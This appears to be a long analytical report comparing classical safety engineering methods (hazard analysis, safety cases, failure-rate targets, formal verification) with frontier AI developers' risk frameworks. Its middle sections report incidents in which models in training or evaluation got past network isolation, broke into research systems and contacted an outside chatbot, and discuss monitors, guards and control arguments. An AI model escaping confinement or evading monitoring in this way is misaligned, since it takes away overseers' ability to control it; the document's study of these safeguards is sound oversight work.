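Three areas met the conditions in April 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, where a model would significantly increase an existing danger, and a "Critical" one, where it would create a new kind of danger. When a model reaches High, staff list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. They match each of these with safeguards and decide how to measure those safeguards and what result is good enough.

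This is a hazard analysis in outline, but OpenAI sets out no procedure, such as STPA's four questions about each control action, for making the list. It relies on its own experts, and sometimes outside ones, to think of the routes to harm.

The five conditions also limit OpenAI's full treatment to dangers it can already test for, whereas safety engineers usually write down a hazard first and work out how to measure it later. An attack on a single hospital would probably not count as severe harm, though OpenAI says other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms. OpenAI puts some dangers that don't meet the conditions on a second list for further research. In 2025 that list included models that undermine the safeguards placed on them.

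In its footnotes, OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its two main internal reports and credits Meta's framework as an influence on the five conditions. The Codex team had borrowed from a military safety standard, but by 2025 the developers seem to have been learning mainly from one another.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI credits two general standards for managing AI risk and a proposal by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks but doesn't name any or explain how they work, so Mylius's finding still fits OpenAI a year later. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta built their 2025 frameworks in much the same way, from threat scenarios and dangerous abilities.

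His finding covers only what companies describe, and a team could run monthly STPA workshops without mentioning them in a public framework.

### Safety cases before OpenAI's change

Google DeepMind was the first frontier developer to require safety cases. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025, the company extended the rule to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

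That requirement applies before a real decision, but the people who apply it work for Google. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of the companies' policies, quotes the framework's examples of suitable bodies for approving a response plan: two Google DeepMind councils and a Google compliance council. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers also published an argument of this kind, that models which fail certain tests are almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming against their developers. Outsiders have also reviewed one of the company's safety cases.

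Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 used a different name, calling for an "affirmative case" once models could do much of the company's research. In it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic tried something close to this early, arguing in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low. METR reviewed the report and published its opinion.

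Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording is a poor guide to what it requires now. The new version introduced regular risk reports, but *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) describes the change as a downgrade under competitive pressure. A company can withdraw a rule it wrote for itself, which the holder of a British nuclear licence cannot do.

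OpenAI had something similar to a safety case well before it adopted the term. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High needs a Safeguards Report, which covers:

1. the ways in which severe harm could happen, each matched to safeguards
2. evidence of how well those safeguards work
3. the risk that remains
4. any notable limits of the information

OpenAI also lists "potential claims" that such a report might support. Several correspond to argument types that Clymer and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is an inability argument, "Reliable and Robust System Oversight" is a control argument, and "Value Alignment" is a trustworthiness argument.

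A model below the High threshold doesn't need such a report, so for most models the decision depends on the capability tests. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it needs an upper bound to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI deals with part of this problem by adding a safety margin, which Varshney would call a safety reserve. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they had.

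OpenAI also commits in that document to recording why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions the justification might no longer hold. An engineer could reasonably call this a short safety case, since it has a claim, reasons and limits on its validity. The public can't judge how good these justifications are without seeing them. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

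### Numerical targets, proofs and outside reviewers

Most of the numbers in the frameworks define how severe a harm must be for the framework to apply. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, which has to comply with the new laws, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A risk target would also need a frequency, such as one incident of that severity in 10,000 years of operation. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm for three of the four kinds of risk in the newer framework, but the tiers it publishes describe only what a model can do.

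xAI came closer in August 2025. Its Risk Management Framework set a limit for release: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This is a number that a test can check, but it limits the model's behaviour and says little about how much harm would follow. If the rate were just under the limit and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 different wordings would get an answer about 64 per cent of the time.

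None of the five companies' frameworks makes formal verification of a model a condition for training or releasing it.

Independent review has appeared in developers' documents for longer. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers and found that all three intended to "explore" oversight by third parties or boards. OpenAI's 2025 commitment is firmer but has several conditions. Outsiders will test a model's abilities "when available and feasible" if OpenAI decides that the release warrants deeper testing. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, may ask for an independent expert opinion. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

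Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rewards this kind of testing. It gave Anthropic the best overall grade but ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with external testers. OpenAI evidently did not need to publish a hazard analysis to lead that category.

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted one like the body that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could be a real change if it had the power to refuse a release, since testers invited by developers can only report what they find.

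### OpenAI's change in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into part of the company's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which jobs could safely restart. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader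 scores the results. The largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also acknowledged that these measures were very costly and delayed its research.

The episode also exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI has to halt development of a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them when it published that text, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it had not yet made the update and was defining stricter requirements while Astra was already in training, a situation that thresholds are meant to prevent.

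That month OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This goes against Leveson's advice to keep a dedicated safety team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* presents the opposing argument that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. Whether the change weakened oversight at OpenAI depends on how much authority the other groups received.

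In a second breach, on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's account. The monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, they missed the standard by a wide margin. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

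OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, during that pause, on 28 September. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

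卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the guidelines in detail. The case has to cover three technical subjects: how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company confines the model, and how it monitors the model in real time. The rest of the procedure is mostly about people:

- **Written dissent.** Someone other than the author looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
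- **Vetoes.** The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run.
- **Accountability.** The senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.
- **Access.** Internal overseers, such as the board's safety committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
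- **Pauses.** A run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate a safety case, such as a newly discovered security hole, the company must have a plan ready to pause every run that the problem affects.
- **Investigation.** After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause in the training process. OpenAI publishes the findings and tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

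Much of this would look familiar to a safety engineer. The written dissent is a sensible protection against "paper safety" because it makes disagreeing someone's job. The pause rule treats the safety case as something that can expire. The release committee in the earlier example needed such a rule when it approved a model based on an outdated test. The rule also doesn't depend on a tired employee deciding at 3 a.m. whether an alarm is real.

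The reviewers are less independent than in the British system, where a nuclear inspector has no stake in whether the plant opens on time. A research chief who wants the run to go ahead can't overrule the head of safety, which is a strong protection on paper. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and at least two of them are responsible for research progress.

The timing is also later than ONR would expect. Reinforcement learning usually begins after a model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so a case written at that point can't influence the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues made this objection to earlier drafts, and it applies here in a weaker form because OpenAI asks for the argument before a later stage of training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues had already counted training and fine-tuning as development, and argued that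 developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

At the end of September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect and writing a fuller framework. On 18 November, it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* and reported that it had introduced safety cases. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to customers, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

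During research, OpenAI relies mainly on confinement and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is reliable enough yet. Frontier models are trained without internet access. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so safety depends more on good behaviour and monitoring. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI has also built a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, down from two and a half hours. The 35 seconds doesn't include any delay before someone gives the order.

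### How far the adoption goes

The table collects the evidence. A practice counts as "required" only if a company has made it a condition of going ahead with training or release.

| | Mentioned | Done at least once | Required before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazard analysis | Google DeepMind, 2024 (FMEA and STPA) | OpenAI, 2021–22 (Codex) | No known example |
| Safety cases | Anthropic, 2025 ("affirmative case"); OpenAI, September 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025; Anthropic, 2025 (pilot report close to a safety case) | Google DeepMind, since February 2025, for release of models at a critical level; OpenAI, guidelines of September 2026 for frontier reinforcement learning, reported as introduced in November |
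| Numerical risk targets | OpenAI, May 2026 (estimates of probability, but no published target) | No known example | None for harm; xAI, August 2025, for the share of restricted requests answered |
| Formal verification of a model | No known example | No known example | No known example |
| Independent review | OpenAI, April 2025 (optional) | Anthropic, 2025 (METR on the sabotage report); OpenAI, 2026 (METR and Redwood Research on the July incident) | OpenAI, November 2026, outside tests of its most capable models before release; no known outside veto |

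"Limited uptake" if anything overstates the adoption of hazard analysis, numerical targets and formal verification. It was an accurate description for safety cases in 2024 but is becoming less accurate. Two of the largest developers now have a rule that ties some decisions to a safety case, and OpenAI's rule covers a stage of training that most earlier drafts did not cover. Adoption is wider still if layered protections, incident investigations and rehearsed shutdowns count as classical methods, although OpenAI could have taken those from computer security as easily as from systems safety.

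A safety-case rule in a company's documents counts as uptake only if the case affects what the company does. In the pauses of 2026, OpenAI changed its plans at considerable cost, but it did so because of two breaches and a worrying capability assessment. There is so far no clear public example of a developer cancelling a run because a reviewer found the safety case inadequate.

*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) offers a practical test for claims of control: a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tried out. OpenAI does fairly well on the number and the stop. Its guidelines give the job titles of the people with a veto, but these are easier to change than a public commitment by a named person. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case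 for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers under pressure would end up approving dangerous work. Published safety cases would let outsiders check whether this is right. But OpenAI's *Safety* news page for 7 October to 9 November lists an addendum to a system card, an update on two models and several policy posts, and none of the titles mentions a safety case.

Companies may also be doing more than they publish. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* mentions in passing that Wang had co-led the company's "safety cases program" after joining from the British AI Security Institute in 2025. Anyone judging OpenAI by its 2025 framework would have missed the programme. Similar work could exist at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. An internal hazard analysis would be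 especially easy to miss, because it would list the company's own weaknesses and there are good security reasons not to publish those.

The same letter is a reason not to read too much into a programme's existence. In it, Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep a promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end or restrict that work. They had an interest in the dispute because they were defending their own conduct, but they had also seen the programme from the inside and did not assume that the commitments would last.

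## The view that frontier models lack the specifications and failure data the methods need

Developers' documents rarely include numerical risk targets or named hazard analyses, and one possible reason is that nobody could apply them properly to a frontier model. Engineers developed the classical methods for machines whose designers could specify what each part should do and count how often it failed. OpenAI gives a version of this explanation when it says that each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. Engineers worked out the statistical part of the argument before modern AI, for software in aircraft and power stations.

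### What engineers usually start from

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the traditional process in eight steps. Both have spent decades on critical software, and they were among the first to propose structured safety cases. For an aircraft's autopilot, engineers would:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail.
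2. State what the autopilot must achieve there, such as holding altitude within a certain range.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Write safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates and a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including any new hazard that a fix introduces.
6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
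7. Build it, and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Write a safety case arguing that all of this was good enough.

Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 hard, because engineers don't understand in detail how a trained model arrives at its answers. A general-purpose model also makes steps 1 to 5 hard, because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it.

A conventional component has a written function, but the National Academies observe that the specification for a trained component is a set of training examples. Suppose engineers train a filter on 50,000 requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. No document defines "harmful" for any other request. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so such a specification "will always be incomplete", and safety depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs that are not among its examples. One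 image system learned to tell bears from dogs partly from snow in the background. This could work well on its examples, so somebody had to think of checking for snow to discover the problem.

Carmakers can limit the conditions in which a trained component operates, known as its operational design domain. They might allow a driving system to run only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather, and fit a detector that prevents it from operating otherwise. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes dividing this domain into scenarios and collecting training data for each one. He thinks machine learning can then fit into standard safety engineering. But he adds that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain outside narrow applications, and that frequent technical changes alter both its scope and the harm it could do.

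FMEA also requires a system that can be divided into parts. The typical self-driving car in the National Academies' report has eight separate computer vision components, and an analyst could list ways for each to fail. A language model has billions of weights, and engineers can't yet reliably divide them into parts with known functions. Entering "the model gives dangerous help" on the form would only restate the hazard.

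Safety records also don't carry over easily from one model to the next. Engineers in older industries gain confidence by changing a trusted design only a little at a time. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an observer initially knows nothing about a company's methods, and n products in a row meet a very demanding standard, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the chance that the next product will fall short is still one in seven. The formula also assumes that the next product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which is optimistic for a model with abilities its predecessors lacked.

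### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures in large aircraft by how much harm they would do. The limits in this table come from the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*. The last column shows how long a single unit would have to run without a failure for testing alone to demonstrate each limit at 95 per cent confidence.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free running needed |
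|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 4 months |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 340,000 years |

The last column follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives:

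p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without failing, we can therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n per hour. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) used a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the expected wait for one failure would be over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

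Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an observer with no prior opinion. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer should believe it will last another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of lasting another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of lasting another million is about one in a thousand.

The target is one failure's share of a limit for the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim was less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure at this lower rate still has about a 10 per cent chance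 of happening at least once.

Aircraft makers can't demonstrate such rates by testing their software either. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA lets them use "development assurance", meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that under this kind of certification, regulators require a very low failure rate but accept evidence that can't establish it.

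Flight software and frontier models have the same shortage of failure data, so the shortage can't by itself explain why only flight software goes through classical assurance. In place of failure data, flight software engineers use development assurance, which depends on checking a design against written requirements. The argument therefore still depends on frontier models' lack of a specification.

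### A billion queries a day

A popular AI service could handle the three billion queries this arithmetic requires within days. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that users were already sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so it would need little more than one day. If no disaster happened in that time, that might suggest its failure rate is below one in a billion.

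But that would be a rate per message, and the aviation limit is per flight hour. At ChatGPT's volume, one severe failure per billion messages would mean two or three every day. To keep severe failures below one a year, the service would need a failure rate of about one in 900 billion messages. Demonstrating that rate would take three years without a severe failure, and few frontier models stay in service unchanged for that long. More traffic wouldn't shorten that time, because a busier service would collect evidence faster but also need a proportionally lower failure rate.

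Most messages also can't produce the harm in question. Suppose one query in a million asks for help breaking into a network. Three days of traffic at a billion queries a day would then include only 3,000 such requests. If the model refused them all, its developer could conclude that it fails on fewer than about one in a thousand.

Even this assumes that trials are independent, but an attacker who fails will try another wording, and one who succeeds may post the trick online. The failure rate for that kind of request can then jump from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent overnight. A long period with few failures before the trick appears is therefore poor evidence of the failure rate afterwards.

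Collecting failure data also requires someone to notice the failures. A plane crash is obvious, but code with a hidden security hole looks like a good answer to the person who asked for it. Butler and Finelli warned that testers must judge every answer as well as run every test. Computing has since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini note that doubts about the judge's trustworthiness now matter more. AI developers often use another model as the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

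The way people use a service also changes. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that test cases must resemble real use for the results to predict anything. Months of harmless conversations are weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave once customers connect it to their email and bank accounts.

A new version then resets much of the count. Even an ordinary bug fix can introduce a worse bug, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Retraining a model usually changes far more than a bug fix does. Some faults also take a very long time to appear. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer can learn a lot about common failures from its logs, but it would rarely need a figure like 10⁻⁹ for those.

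### When two safeguards fail together

Another way to reach a very low failure rate is to combine safeguards that each have a modest one, like the earlier filter and refusal training that each missed 1 harmful request in 100. Testers can confirm figures of that size fairly quickly. The chance that a request gets past both safeguards is:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(refusal training misses, given that the filter missed)

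The combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the misses are independent, so that the last term is still 1 in 100.

The safeguards can often miss the same requests even if they share no flaw. Suppose 98 per cent of harmful requests are easy, and both safeguards always stop them. The other 2 per cent are hard, perhaps because they are in a rare language, and each safeguard misses half of these at random. Each still misses 1 request in 100 overall. Together they miss a quarter of the hard requests, or 1 in 200 of all harmful requests, which is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why separately written programs fail together, because an input that one program fails on is probably difficult.

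*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1984 test by Knight and Leveson, who later developed STPA, of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities worked separately from the same carefully checked requirements to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Of these, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of a million test cases. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight versions failed at once. Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The programs were short and all the programmers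 were students, so the tenfold difference may not apply elsewhere.

Butler and Finelli illustrate how much depends on this assumption with three versions of a control program that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given run. The chance that the system fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if the versions fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² if they don't. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as proving the whole system safe. The FAA accordingly treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent, and it doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

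AI models make similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

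These are exam questions rather than attacks, so they don't show how much the failures of a particular filter and model overlap. A company can measure this at rates around 1 in 10,000 by collecting requests that got past the filter and trying them on the model, but it can't do so at 1 in a billion.

### Comparing 97 per cent with 10⁻⁹

The National Academies illustrate the gap between machine learning and safety engineering by comparing accuracy. The best computer vision algorithm they cite correctly classifies 97.0 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They say a safety-critical system commonly needs an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999 per cent accuracy.

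These numbers are in different units. The first is a share of photographs. The National Academies give no unit for the second, but in aviation 10⁻⁹ is a limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour. Suppose a car's camera system classifies ten images a second. With 3 per cent errors, it would make more than 1,000 mistakes an hour. Most would be harmless, such as confusing two breeds of dog, and the next image would correct some of the others. The gap between the system's rate of dangerous failures and an hourly limit is surely enormous, but to measure it, engineers would have to know how many of the mistakes are dangerous and how many of those get past the radar, the brakes and the driver.

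The National Academies want engineers to build systems that are safer than their trained components, for example by adding radar that works when the camera fails, or by having a component signal when its output is uncertain. They do not conclude that machine learning is unusable, but their committee concentrated on physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid, not chatbots.

### How systems safety replies

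An analyst using STPA begins with losses and constraints and doesn't need a specification of each component. In the hospital example, the analysts could rule out the release of a dangerous model and find that the test report lacked a version number without having a specification of the model or any failure rates.

Aviation's record suggests that this kind of work matters more than verifying components. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The problems have been in the requirements themselves. Before the Boeing 737 MAX's two fatal crashes, for example, its designers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could feed false data to the flight control software.

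But STPA can't remove the difficulty altogether, because the company still depends on incomplete tests to find out whether a particular version of its model will break into a hospital network on request. STPA helps the company decide what to test and what to do if the tests are wrong.

Safety engineers can also deal with unreliable parts by putting them inside a system that limits what they can do. Operators of a nuclear reactor, for example, measure a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow instead of following every reaction in the core, and a separate protection system acts if these quantities leave a safe range. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a protection system a guard, and think engineers can assure it much more strongly than the complicated system it monitors.

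A guard may also need only a modest failure rate. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reports that the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure would demonstrate this. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for the station's overall protection system as 10⁻⁷ per demand, so other protection had to reduce the failure rate by a further factor of 10,000. Multiplying the two rates is, again, valid only if the failures are independent.

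Guards work best where checking an action is much easier than choosing it. A simple program can detect whether a training job has opened an internet connection, with no information about how the model works. OpenAI's breaches in 2026 showed that network restrictions can fail, but engineers can find and close the gaps as they would any ordinary defect. Deciding whether a piece of code is an attack or a legitimate security test is much harder. The guard is then usually another trained model, which has an incomplete specification of its own and may fail on the same cases as the model it checks.

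### Where Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance could go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose models, but they don't think this excuses developers from trying. They see three ways AI assurance could fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul could address the wrong risks, because they concentrate on catastrophes caused by malicious users without explaining how anyone selected those scenarios. Ordinary mistakes could also become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers choose some representative applications and take each through all eight steps. This is a sensible way to deal with the lack of a defined environment, because a developer that sells a coding assistant knows a lot about how customers use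 it, even if it can't foresee every use of the underlying model.

Nuclear engineers also face an unlimited range of possible events. They design the plant to withstand the worst credible ones, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same approach for AI but concede that it may be hard to find a set of events that covers enough. Engineers can rank tsunamis by height, but there is no similar scale for the ways people might misuse a chatbot.

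The techniques could also be too weak for the risks. Red-teaming and random testing give very low confidence, and putting more effort into everyday methods doesn't give the confidence a critical system needs. The methods lack a theory that connects what testers measured to what the decision-maker needs to know. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that none of the corporate or national frameworks they examined mentioned guards or layered defences. Developers relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. This criticism is now partly out of date, since OpenAI relies mainly on confinement and monitoring while a model is in research.

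Finally, developers could fail to explain their claims to the public. Bloomfield and Rushby want a short statement of why a system is safe and under what conditions, and see a use for "counter-cases", which are arguments that it is unsafe. Reviewers should record specific doubts, called defeaters, within the case. The developer must then refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. These steps don't require a complete specification of the model.

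### Which methods the explanation covers

The technical explanation best accounts for the lack of numerical targets on catastrophic harm. A company could publish a target of no more than one disaster in 10,000 years, but it couldn't show by testing that a new model meets it. It could set and test more modest targets, for example that a monitoring system misses no more than one planted attack in 1,000. The evidence would apply only to attacks like the planted ones, but statistical difficulty explains the lack of such targets less well.

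FMEA doesn't work on the inside of a language model because the model has no separable parts, but the equipment and procedures around it do. Filters crash, alerts go out when the people receiving them are asleep, and someone copies the wrong version to a server. A team could list these failures and rate their severity, though it would often have to guess how frequently they occur. Khlaaf and her colleagues had little quantitative data when they rated Codex's hazards, but their analysis was still useful.

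Dietterich suggests improving such guesses by counting near misses as well as accidents. In his example, a car passes a pedestrian at the required distance of two metres, but only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. The car's records show no problem, although the car would have violated the distance requirement if the pedestrian had stood still. An AI company could similarly record each time an alert person, rather than a safeguard, stopped something dangerous. Near misses can't establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, but they can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt.

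This explanation hardly applies to STPA, because analysts can draw the control structure of a company and its model without knowing what any of the weights do. It partly applies to safety cases, because anyone can write the argument but the evidence for a strong claim may not exist. A company can then make a narrower claim, limited to a particular version, a particular group of users and a few months.

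Judging by their published documents, developers have adopted safety cases more than STPA. If missing specifications were the main obstacle, STPA should have been easier to adopt, since it doesn't have to prove that anything is safe. Developers may have favored safety cases because they can build them largely from tests they already run, while STPA would be extra work.

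## Whether formal verification can be applied to frontier models

Missing specifications are a bigger problem for formal verification than for any other classical method, because a proof needs an exact statement to prove. Frontier models are also far larger than the networks researchers can verify. Better tools and faster computers help with size, but even a model with only ten nodes couldn't be verified if nobody could write down what it must not do.

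### What a proof about a neural network covers

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, the property in the earlier example of a slightly blurred stop sign. Take an input x, such as a photograph that the network labels correctly, and a small distance ε. The network is robust at x if:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

For photographs, the distance is usually measured as the largest change to any one pixel. A verifier calculates limits on the network's output for all the permitted changes at once.

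The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation, in which the verifier carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Consider a node that computes ReLU(2a − 3b), where ReLU is a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [−0.1, 0.1]. Then:

- 2a lies in [1.8, 2.2].
- −3b lies in [−0.3, 0.3].
- Their sum lies in [1.5, 2.5].
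- ReLU changes nothing, because every value in that range is positive.

The node's output therefore lies in [1.5, 2.5], and this range is exact.

The calculated ranges become too wide at the next layer. Suppose a second node computes ReLU(2a + 3b), which also lies in [1.5, 2.5], and the next layer adds the two outputs. Adding the ranges gives [3, 5]. But b cancels out, so the true sum is 4a, which lies in [3.6, 4.4]. The calculated range is two and a half times as wide as the true one because the method treats the two nodes as unrelated, when both depend on the same a and b. If the network gives the right label whenever the sum is above 3.2, the label is always right, but the method can't prove this because its calculated range extends down to 3.

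These errors build up quickly. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used plain intervals instead of a tighter method for some steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. This moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by about 750 to 790 in a six-layer one.

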